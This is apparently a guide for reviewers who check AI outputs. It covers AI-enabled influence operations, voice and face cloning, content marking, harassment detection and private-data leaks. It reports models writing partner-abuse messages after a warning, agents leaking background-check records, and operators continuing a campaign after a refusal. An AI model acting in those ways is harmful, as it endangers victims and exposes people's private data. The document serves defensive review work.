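| Likely result | Laughter | Stolen passwords | Money sent within minutes |
| AI origin disclosed? | Yes, in the title | No | No |
| Decision | Deliver | Withhold; offer a briefing on such emails | Withhold; alert a human reviewer |

Small changes would reverse these decisions. If the prime minister said halfway through the speech that voting had moved to Thursday, the reviewer should withhold the speech, even though the rest is obviously a joke, because someone could cut out that sentence and circulate it without the title. The reviewer could approve a birthday message to the father in the daughter's cloned voice if she had agreed to the clone and the message disclosed it.

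The bank notice could be legitimate if the bank had asked for it, but a link to the bank's own website does not prove that it did. The Russian espionage operator in Anthropic's account mainly used a kind of phishing that abuses the genuine sign-in process of cloud email services, so a reviewer who looked only for a fake login page would have found nothing wrong. It is safer to ask what access the recipient would give away by following the instructions.

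### What people asked the models to do

Some of the outputs in the companies' threat reports would be easy to catch, but much of the other misuse looked like office work. In one of the easy cases, romance scammers who were probably defrauding hundreds of people a month had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, meaning the amount they hoped to take in a final payment.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two groups of accounts that the company banned, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators worked across Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they used the model to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of their false claims spread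 widely enough to prompt official denials. Output review might have stopped the documents and scripts. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators creating campaign material. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors.

In one of those reports, the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru. They said they had emailed schools in May 2026 and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites a Peruvian news report that one such event took place. A far-right member of the European Parliament then responded to a Polish story about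 it.

OpenAI rated the operation 5 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an influence campaign spreads. It had never disrupted one at that level before. The operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so press coverage is better evidence of their success than their own reports.

The same operators secretly ran a research organisation, the Social Research Center. Lautman (2026) notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Local employees did the research, apparently in good faith and without knowing that they worked for Russians. Because people did this research themselves, a check on AI outputs couldn't catch it.

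The Iranian operators relied on the model more for the published material. They invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft pitches to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that this would have been much harder a few years ago.

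A reviewer who saw only one of those articles would have had little reason to stop it. The same was true of outputs in several other operations that OpenAI disrupted.

| Operation | Output that looked ordinary alone | Evidence of deception elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian articles | A polished article, or a pitch to an editor | Seven invented authors |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | A progress report for a manager | The report described fake identities and forged emails |
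| Scam recovery service | A translated chat message | Forged lawyers' credentials and demands for fees in advance |
| Emails to US officials and analysts, probably from China | An invitation to paid consulting work | A fake company, unusually generous terms and vague duties |
| Campaign for an alleged cult leader in Argentina | A short item of general news | "Local" news pages with managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan |
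| Russian content farm | One comment about politics | Seven posts from one prompt, six of which appeared on different accounts |

The consulting emails are the closest to ordinary business. OpenAI acknowledges that these requests sometimes resembled plausible recruitment, and it found no evidence that anyone replied. The users asked for subject lines that created urgency and for "subtle psychological cues", but plenty of sales staff might want the same. Better evidence of deception was that the emails stayed vague about the work and always tried to move the conversation to a video call, whereas a real recruiter can usually give a job title, a credible employer and a link to a posting.

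Requests to hide the use of AI are weaker evidence of deception. One user who wrote articles about African politics asked for text that avoided em dashes and read like a human journalist's. Many honest writers dislike em dashes, so a reviewer should count such a request only alongside other signs, such as an invented author.

An output can help deceive people without containing a deceptive message. Anthropic found a commercial influence service that used Claude to decide when its fake accounts would comment, like or share. A reviewer looking for propaganda might approve an output that only tells an account to like a post. An operation can also use one company's model to prepare prompts for another's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. The reviewer should judge such a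 prompt by the video it would produce, because the other company's reviewer won't see the conversation behind it.

A refusal doesn't necessarily end an operation. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The campaign reached few people, and the YouTube videos OpenAI found had only single-digit views. The status report revealed more about the campaign than the original request had, so a reviewer who only refused to edit it would waste useful evidence.

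### How much the AI-written text mattered

The Russian content farm used one prompt to generate seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. Views ranged from 57, on an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, on an account with more than 600,000. Since all the posts came from the same model and prompt, OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

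The comparison supports this, but audience size may not explain the whole difference, because the larger account had roughly 700 times as many followers and its post got about 2,600 times as many views. The posts were also worded differently, and nobody assigned them to accounts at random. View counts also don't measure whether readers believed a post. Testing persuasion would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to read different texts and compares their opinions afterwards.

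Other cases fit the same pattern. *Cheap Tricks*, by Graphika, a company that studies online influence networks, describes AI-enabled campaigns that mass-produced poor content and got minimal engagement. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's finding that operations that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The Iranian operation used both methods, and OpenAI rated its articles 4 for reach and its social media comments only 2.

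A reviewer with limited time should prioritize outputs addressed to people whose authority would make a falsehood more credible if they repeated it, such as editors, school heads and officials. A convincing email to one of them may do more harm than hundreds of comments from accounts that nobody follows. Detecting such an email is harder to automate than counting near-identical comments, because a single well-written deceptive email looks like an ordinary one.

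### Voices and faces

A recording of someone's voice does not prove that they agreed to have it cloned, so a cloning service has to check consent before it creates the voice. It can do this in several ways, some of which give stronger proof than others.

| Check | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The user ticks a box promising to have permission | The user has accepted responsibility | Anyone can tick the box |
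| The speaker reads out a sentence that the service has just chosen | Someone with that voice was probably present | A fraudster may play a clone made elsewhere |
| The speaker proves their identity and signs a permission | Who agreed, and to which uses | The papers may be forged |
| The service compares the voice with a list of public figures | The voice doesn't belong to someone on the list | Private people, who aren't on it |

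The freshly chosen sentence helps because a fraudster can often find recordings of the victim online, but probably not one in which the victim says those exact words. It would stop most people who tried to clone a relative's voice from a holiday video. The speaker may still not understand what the clone is for, so the service should also state the purpose in the sentence the speaker reads.

Consent to the use of a voice covers only the uses the person agreed to. An actor who licenses their voice for audiobooks hasn't agreed to its use in calls to pensioners about their bank accounts. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the European Union's requirement that consent to realistic sexual images of a real person be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Requiring consent to be specific is a good guide for other uses of a voice or face as well.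 The service can record the permitted uses with the voice and have the reviewer compare each new script with them.

The script and the voice for a recording often come from different companies. When the Russian operators had ChatGPT write scripts for audio recordings, a reviewer at OpenAI could read the scripts but couldn't know whose voice would be used. The company running a speech service knows which voice the user chose, but may not know why they want the recording. It should at least review the script before generating any audio, which a reviewer built for text can do.

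Face-swapping raises the same problem, and the software may run on the user's own computer, where there may be no consent check or output review. One of the accounts behind the consulting emails asked ChatGPT how to install FaceFusion, a face-swapping program, with its live mode. The model answered from the program's public website and documentation. OpenAI notes that such requests can resemble legitimate software installation, and the baseline argument supports answering them. But these users described themselves as novices, asked for simple steps, and were inviting officials to video calls on behalf of a fake company. A reviewer who could see this history should have withheld the instructions.

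### What a mark on AI content can do

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark their output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?* explains that the duty has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that came onto the market from that date, and that an amendment gave providers of older systems until December 2, 2026. Providers don't have to mark content from before August 2.

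The fine for breaking the rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A large company with a turnover of €1 billion risks a fine of up to €30 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks up to €300,000. Jarovsky also quotes the law's exemption for systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in. The exemption is sensible for a spelling checker, but it might also cover some of the Iranian operators' requests if ChatGPT only polished articles they had already written.

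A machine-readable mark may be invisible to people, so a separate rule covers visible labels. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, explains that deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest need a clear label. The label must appear by the time someone first sees the content, according to AI News, and text that has been through normal newsroom review doesn't need one.

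According to the law firm PLMJ, the same code, which is voluntary, describes marking content with digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark, with fingerprinting and logging as additional measures.

- Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the content. The signature shows whether anyone has altered it, but a screenshot or a copied paragraph leaves it behind.
- A watermark is a pattern within the content, such as tiny changes to the pixels or the sound. It can survive a screenshot, though heavy editing may damage it.
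- With fingerprinting, the provider stores a compact description of each output and compares suspicious files with it later. This can work after someone has removed the other marks, but only for that provider's outputs.

Companies that sign the code also agree to keep metadata marks on content that users upload for editing, where technically feasible. They must forbid users from deliberately removing metadata from AI content, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body. A contract term like this is unlikely to deter someone already using a false name to commit fraud.

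Marks help most when the person sharing the content isn't trying to deceive anyone or doesn't know how to remove them. A social network can then label AI pictures automatically on upload, and a newspaper can check a photograph for a mark before printing it. If someone generated the picture of a politician taking an envelope and posted the original file, the network could use the mark to warn readers within seconds.

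A mark doesn't show whether the content is true or whether the person in it agreed. It may appear on a genuine photograph improved with an AI tool, and a dishonest politician could point to it to dismiss the whole picture. The absence of a mark is weak evidence that content is real. The Chinese campaign against dissidents ran models on its own computers, so nobody outside could make sure a watermark stayed on. The Social Research Center's articles needed no mark because people had written them, but readers were still wrong about who was paying for the research.

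A father who gets a scam call in an AI clone of his daughter's voice can't hear a watermark in the audio. For the watermark to protect him, his phone or phone company would have to detect it during the call and warn him before he sends the money.

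## Checking for harassment, threats and abuse of a person

A reviewer checking for abuse has to work out what the output would do to a real person. Looking for deception won't catch an abusive message, because it can hurt even when the recipient knows exactly who sent it and why. This differs from a scam call that imitates a daughter's voice, which fails if her father realises it isn't her.

### What counts as harassment

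Harassment has a target, hostile or degrading content, and either repetition or a call for others to join in. One rude message to a former friend has only the first two, so a chatbot can write it or suggest a calmer version. Twenty such messages, written for the user to send over a month, are harassment even if none is worse than the first. A threat to hurt someone is serious enough to withhold even if it would be sent only once.

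Published definitions often leave the reviewer to decide what counts as harassment. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) quotes OpenAI's moderation category as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target", which doesn't explain what makes language harassing. *AI and Online Safety*, a discussion paper from New Zealand's online safety organisation, Netsafe, lists exclusion, trolling and stalking alongside abusive messages, so a rule that covers only insults would miss most of that list.

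Several legitimate kinds of output look like harassment.

| Look-alike | Why it is legitimate | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | It concerns what someone did, such as a plumber's bad repair | It mocks the plumber's children or urges readers to phone at night |
| Insult in fiction | The victim is invented | The victim has a real classmate's name and school |
| Quotation | The output attributes the insult and discusses it | One line of discussion introduces a page of insults |
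| Counter-speech (a reply to hateful speech) | It repeats a claim in order to reject it | It threatens the person who made the claim |
| Help for a victim | The user received the messages and wants to understand, report or answer them | The user wants a threat to send back |

A reviewer that blocks every output containing an abuser's words will also block outputs that help the person who received them. For example, it would break the tool described in *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), which uses the surrounding conversation to detect harassment and then drafts replies to it.

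Threats can also appear in a prompt whose answer looks harmless. This year OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. He had set a deadline and described places she often went, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *USA Today* report. An officer who read two months of his messages saw rehearsal and planning in them rather than vague venting. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that he later pleaded guilty. In such a conversation, even a gym's opening hours could help the user find the victim, so the reviewer should send the answer to a person before it is delivered.

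### Why word lists fail in both directions

The simplest reviewer uses a word list to search for slurs and insults. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested this approach on public test sentences about groups of people. Some sentences were harmless but resembled abuse, such as counter-speech and friendly swearing, and others expressed hatred without a slur, a swear word or an open insult. In English, the word list flagged 52.7% of the harmless sentences and missed 60.7% of the hateful ones. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of sentence was 43%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

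A longer list missed only 45.7% of the hateful sentences but flagged 70.2% of the harmless ones. Most of the hateful sentences it caught contained words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of the false alarms.

Checking the context of flagged words can remove some false alarms with little effort. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes a word list for chat logs with a filter for long pasted passages, such as books, fiction and code. The filter removed about a quarter of the flags for insults and threats. The word list still misses abuse that contains none of its words. For instance, one harmful output in the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues recommends constant criticism and isolation to wear down someone's confidence.

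### Outputs that enable abuse

An output can help an abuser without insulting anyone. A plan to monitor or isolate a partner may read like relationship advice, with regular check-ins, location sharing and fewer evenings with friends who are "bad for us". A batch of comments for posting from many accounts may contain only mild complaints, all about the same teacher. A blackmail script may politely make a demand, set a deadline and express regret about who might see the pictures, which may be sexual deepfakes.

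Victims of abuse ask about the same subjects as abusers, including tracking, passwords and secrecy. The reviewer can tell their requests apart by looking at who gains control.

| | Controlling someone | Planning for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Whose phone, accounts or movements? | The other person's | The user's own |
| Friends, money and transport | The other person loses access | The user regains access |
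| If the other person says no | They face anger, exposure or some other penalty | Nothing, because the plan doesn't need their agreement |
| Purpose of secrecy | To hide surveillance from the person under it | To hide an escape from the person doing the watching |

Secrecy alone is therefore a poor warning sign. An abuser may also claim to be the victim, but the reviewer often doesn't have to decide who is telling the truth. Instructions for finding a tracking app on one's own phone are safe to give to either partner, while instructions for hiding one on a partner's phone shouldn't be given to anyone in the couple. A request for a former partner's address is harder to judge, and the reviewer must also apply the privacy rule.

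AI models are less careful about abuse between partners than about abuse of strangers. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested six models in December 2025 by asking them for first-person messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking a woman or threatening her. Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash each refused fewer than 1% of 1,600 prompts. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 96.6%.

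The researchers then used 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in how they described the victim. When they changed a phrase like "a stranger" to one like "my wife", ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often and Claude 10.8 times as often. They had favoured the kinds of prompts on which models had already failed, so these ratios don't describe ordinary use. But the pattern also appears in the full set, where Claude complied with 30 of 320 prompts about a spouse or live-in partner and 1 of 320 about a stranger.

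In 43 of its 54 failures, Claude gave a warning and then wrote the message anyway. A reviewer has to judge the message itself, because the user can delete the warning. All six models refused almost everything when the prompt began with a note citing the European Union's directive on violence against women. The experiment tested models that write messages, not reviewers, but it suggests two easy precautions. A rule should name partner abuse explicitly, and its author should test it by swapping "stranger" for "wife".

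Sometimes the victim asks for the harmful output. Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, gave seven models a request from a woman whose boyfriend wanted to track her location. She asked for a letter to him apologising for having refused, taking all the blame and promising to comply. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote it in any of the nine languages tested. The other five refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. Some replies criticised the boyfriend's demand but then supplied a letter agreeing to it. The reviewer should judge the letter separately from the rest of the reply, since the boyfriend may read only the letter.

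The researchers looked for replies that called the partner's actions controlling, countered the woman's self-blame and left the decision to her. They also counted declining to write the letter as protective, which is debatable. A woman who is afraid of her partner may need to calm him that evening, and a refusal doesn't help her do that. A short draft that accepts no blame and promises nothing may help her more.

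Answers to victims can also be harmful because of what they omit. Chang and colleagues cite an expert review in which 60% of answers about technology-facilitated abuse lacked critical safety warnings. Removing a tracking app, for example, may alert the person who installed it.

### Three pairs with different verdicts

Each pair below shares most of its words.

| Deliver | Withhold | Deciding fact |
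|---|---|---|
| Steps for seeing who can view the location of the user's phone, and for removing a viewer without an alert | Steps for seeing who can view the location of the girlfriend's phone, and for adding a viewer without an alert | Whose phone it is |
| "Mr Hall lost my son's exam and won't discuss it. Please look into this.", written for one parent | The same complaint, reworded for 30 accounts that one person runs | Whether a real sender stands behind each message |
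| "Pay me the £400 by Friday, or I'll take the invoice to the small claims court." | "Pay me the £400 by Friday, or I'll take the photos to your husband." | What happens if the recipient refuses |

In the third pair, a court can decide whether the debt exists. The photos have nothing to do with the debt and only make refusal painful, which the reviewer can tell from the output alone. For the complaint about Mr Hall, the reviewer has to see the whole batch or the request behind it. If thirty parents each ask for help with their own complaint, they should all get it.

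Sabadin and colleagues give a harder example, in which the harmful and harmless messages are identical. An unknown adult writes "don't tell your mum about our chats" to a 13-year-old, and so does an older sibling who is planning a surprise present. Only the sender and the rest of the conversation distinguish grooming from a family secret, so a reviewer who doesn't know the sender should ask for more context before approving the message. The researchers found no public test set with pairs like this for grooming, coercion or scams, so a good benchmark score doesn't show that a reviewer can distinguish the harmful message from the harmless one.

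### How well reviewers detect abuse

The best systems that Waibl and colleagues tested detected 93–96% of harmful content, but their benchmark has no separate score for harassment. Tests on hate speech are more relevant, although they concern groups more than individuals.

Sabadin and colleagues tested three guard models on the same kinds of sentences as the word list. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmless look-alikes the system flagged, and the second is the share of implicit hate it missed.

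| | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% / 15.0% | 43.4% / 49.7% | 22.7% / 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

PolyGuard catches almost all hateful sentences in English, but it also flags most of the harmless ones. A different threshold would change that balance, so the researchers also measured how often a system scores a hateful sentence above a harmless one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. PolyGuard reached 87% in English, where individual native speakers reached 99% on a comparable measure. The larger Qwen3Guard beat the smaller one by 11 points in English, but both scored 54% on Hindi written in Latin letters. Using a larger model may therefore widen the gap between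 languages.

These guard models judge requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, so hate speech sentences are outside their intended task. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems, and so may gain from the finding that existing systems do badly. The test sentences and models are public, so others can repeat the test.

The Hindi figures also show why an audit needs both error rates. The word list caught none of the hateful Hindi sentences, yet it would look perfectly fair in an audit that counted only false positives, because it flagged no harmless ones.

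### Unequal errors across dialects and groups

Research on this problem predates chatbots. Sabadin and colleagues summarise a 2019 study in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. In 2021, researchers found that a widely used toxicity service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts more toxic than those of white nationalists. Those classifiers are now outdated, but the problem has persisted in newer systems.

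*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 language models on 20 pairs of messages with the same content, one in Standard American English and the other in African American English. Eighteen models labeled the African American English version toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 labeled it angry more often, by an average of 15.3 points. Twenty pairs is a small sample, and the models answered yes-or-no questions without a detailed policy. Still, a reviewer that mistakes dialect for anger will probably also find hostility in messages that aren't hostile.

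Some reviewers make the opposite error and flag harmless text. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a model rewrite 4,616 image prompts in five English dialects and ran them through safety filters. One filter flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. OpenAI's moderation service rarely flagged harmless prompts, but it caught 30.0% of the harmful ones in Standard American English and only 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. The prompts covered many kinds of harm, so these figures don't measure harassment alone. Retraining the first filter on equal amounts of each dialect largely removed its bias.

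Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with affection or pride, are even harder to judge. Chance and Chang tested eight current or recent systems and an older toxicity service on 300 posts containing such words, each labelled by at least five members of the relevant community. Overall agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Nearly every system scored below zero on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, although it was designed for requests to chatbots, not ordinary posts like these.

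When the researchers told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language is not a violation, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for abusive ones. They interpret this as a general lowering of scores, which raises the risk of missing abuse, although scores for reclaimed uses fell about twice as far. Similar definitions made Llama 3 and WildChat less accurate. An author who adds such an exception should test it on abusive uses of the same words.

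Small tests can also exaggerate unfairness. Suppose a reviewer has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten dialects, and an auditor tests 100 cases per dialect. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by an average of 9.2 percentage points through chance alone. An auditor needs about 200 cases per dialect for an 80% chance of detecting one dialect with an error rate ten points higher, and about 800 to detect a five-point difference.

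### Free expression and broad rules

A broad harassment rule can protect people from criticism they deserve. A rule against humiliating people, read literally, would forbid an accurate article about a mayor's expenses that may humiliate the mayor. The reviewer's mistakes also affect some groups more than others. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) analysed about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, some of them 2023 versions. The services wrongly flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. A broad rule can therefore silence the people it is meant to protect. Output review can also block a draft that the user would never have sent.

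Defenders of such rules reply that harassment silences people too. Hartmann and colleagues note that users may leave a platform that doesn't protect them, and that the services they tested also missed implicit hate. If a chatbot refuses a request, the user can also still write the message alone. This is harder for people who depend on AI to write, perhaps because they have a disability or are working in a second language.

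The reply justifies rules against threats, blackmail and organised campaigns, which can all drive someone out of public life, but not a rule against embarrassing people. The reviewer should allow a furious open letter about the mayor's expenses, but withhold fifty versions of it addressed to the mayor's daughter at school.

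## Checking for private data

An output can endanger someone by revealing private data, even if its tone is polite. If a chatbot adds the mayor's home address to an open letter about expenses, an angry reader can find the mayor's home. Doxxing like this often comes with threats, but the reviewer has to catch it even when there are none. Private data also leaks by accident, for example when an assistant puts the medical reason for an absence into a calendar entry that the whole office can read.

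### How private data gets into an output

Language models can repeat parts of their training data word for word. For *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), Subramani, Ghate and Diab took 483 personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, from the training documents of an older open model, Pythia-6.9b. When they gave the model the text that came before each detail, it reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly. The smallest model in the same family reproduced 2.7%.

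Users rarely have the preceding text, so ordinary chats should produce fewer such leaks. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar objection, that clues in a prompt can inflate estimates of memorisation. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare text, repeated text, larger models and longer prompts among the conditions that can increase memorisation. But an operator can't rely on repetition to predict which details will leak, because a detail's frequency was a poor guide in the synthetic data used in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026).

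Private data can also come from material the system reads or conclusions it draws while working.

| Route | Example | Visible in the output | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised from training | A chatbot gives a stranger's phone number | The number, but not whether it is real | A search for the number |
| Copied from a file or search result | An email to a hiring manager includes a background check | The detail and often the recipient | The file and the reason it exists |
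| Carried over from another conversation | A dinner invitation mentions the user's divorce | The detail | The stored memory |
| Inferred from clues | A reply names the street in a photo of a house | The conclusion | The photo or text behind it |
| Built into a profile by an agent | A page lists a woman's employer, gym and route to work | The collection, if it is all in one output | The agent's searches and earlier outputs |

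A reviewer usually can't tell where a personal detail in an output came from. A memorised phone number looks the same as an invented one. If the output presents a number as a private person's, withholding it is safer in either case, because even an invented number may belong to somebody else.

A profile in a single output is the easiest to recognise. It is much harder to spot an output that contains no private detail but lets the recipient work one out. In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) describe a meeting agenda whose references to "remediation actions" and deviations from a procedure revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review.

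An agent's final reply may also show no private data even though the agent has sent some elsewhere. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe warn that a final output without personal data doesn't prove that connected components processed none, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*. The reviewer therefore has to treat an agent's emails, calendar entries and tool calls as outputs too.

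### Finding personal details in text

Detection usually starts with short rules that quickly find data with a recognisable form, such as email addresses. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), rules scored between 88% and 100% F1 on nine kinds of structured identifier, including email addresses and bank cards. Rules do badly when harmless text has the same form. Presidio is a widely used open-source tool that combines patterns with name recognition. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), about three in four of its flags on maths tutoring text were wrong (about 25% precision) because it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers.

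Checking the nearby words can prevent many of these errors. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) defines 12 kinds of identifier, stating for each what counts, what evidence the text must contain and exactly which characters to mark. Sixteen digits count as a card number after "my credit card number is" but not after "your order number is". The last four digits of a card count if the text identifies them. A number that fails the arithmetic check for card numbers still counts, because such checks vary by country and another program can apply them later.

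Names and street addresses have no fixed form, so the next step is to use a model that has learned to recognise them in sentences. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download, marks private names, addresses, phone numbers and five other kinds of detail. It depends heavily on words that identify these details. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports how many details the filter found with and without such words in a stress test on synthetic sentences.

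| | No clue | Clue before the detail | Clue after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Private addresses | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| Names | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |

The filter missed more than half the addresses, even when a clue came just before them. This is a serious weakness when checking for doxxing, because a home address is often the most dangerous detail. The model card warns operators that the filter does not guarantee anonymity.

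Patterns and recognisers only find possible private details. The last step is to judge whether each detail belongs in the output. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes that developers increasingly use language models to assess privacy violations in free text. A general model may need training for this. In *CAPID* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B was 51% accurate at judging whether a personal detail was relevant to a user's question, and 93% accurate after training on the task.

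### How much detectors miss

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records, 40 in each of 25 languages. It separately measured how well the detectors found highly sensitive details, such as health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Detector | F1, all details | Highly sensitive details found |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 19.5% | 7% |
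| GLiNER | 32.0% | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 51.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.7% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.6% | 77% |

Presidio does worst on highly sensitive details, where a miss could do the most harm. It also found only 2% of partial mentions, such as a name with an initial, while Claude found 84%. The Privacy Filter's 57% overstates its performance, because much of it comes from broad labels for account and identity numbers, and the filter has no label for religion. The people who checked the data disagreed more about which details were highly sensitive than about anything else, so the right-hand column is less certain than the middle one.

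Separate tests of the Privacy Filter show the same difference between structured and unstructured details. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found average F1 scores of 78% for email addresses and 76% for phone numbers, but 49% for addresses and 40% for names. On synthetic medical consultations, only 32% of the filter's flags matched the labels. But de Bourcy and colleagues point out that those labels cover only the person who wrote the text. A flag on the writer's sister's name therefore counts as a mistake, although a reviewer might well want it.

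Labels can change a score more than the choice of detector does. On one benchmark, Hsu and Berlin's detector found 92.3% of the social security numbers when scored against their own labels, but only 23.7% when the same outputs were scored against the original labels. Many of the original labels covered codes with nothing nearby to show what they were. Two AI judges examined a sample of disputed labels across five categories; one agreed with Hsu and Berlin in 68% of cases and the other in 72%. Some of the remaining cases were foreign identity numbers that an informed reader could recognise by their format. A designer should therefore compare the labelling rules before comparing scores.

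Hsu and Berlin set their detector so that it wrongly flagged each kind of identifier in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. With 12 kinds of identifier, up to 1.2% of conversations could get a wrong flag, which is too many for automatic blocking.

### One address in three settings

A reviewer with a perfect detector would still have to judge whether an address should be in an output. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a disclosure is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect to share with a doctor but not with a bank's loan officer.

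The theory describes each disclosure by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may be shared. Suppose three outputs contain the address 14 Mill Lane.

| | Delivery note | News report | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | A shop's AI assistant | A newspaper | A chatbot with web search |
| Recipient | The courier | The public | An unidentified user |
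| Person concerned | The customer | The owner of a house that burned down | A woman who left an angry restaurant review |
| Information | Name and address | Where the fire was | Address, workplace and the time she gets home |
| Condition | Use it to deliver the parcel | Report what the public needs to know | None that she accepted |
| Decision | Deliver | Deliver with the street but no house number | Withhold |

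The woman's address may already be public in a property register, her employer on a networking site and her running times in a fitness app. She agreed to each disclosure separately, if at all, and a stranger could work out when to wait outside her house from a profile that combines them, but not from any one of those sites. The baseline argument, that the information is already available, is therefore weak for profiles and for other outputs that combine scattered information.

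A small change can reverse a decision. The delivery note would leak private data if the assistant posted it in a public reply to a complaint. The news report could include the house number if the police had already published it in an appeal for witnesses.

The theory is less helpful when people disagree about the norms. Neighbours may think they deserve to know which house burned down, while the owner may not want visitors. Researchers who build tests often avoid such disputes by keeping only clear cases. A checklist has to cover the disputed cases too, so its author should choose a default, such as giving the street but not the house number, and write it into the rule.

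### What agents give away

Agents often leak private data because they read a lot of it in their ordinary work. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 office tasks. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent included a sensitive background-check record. The agents could have completed every task without revealing anything protected.

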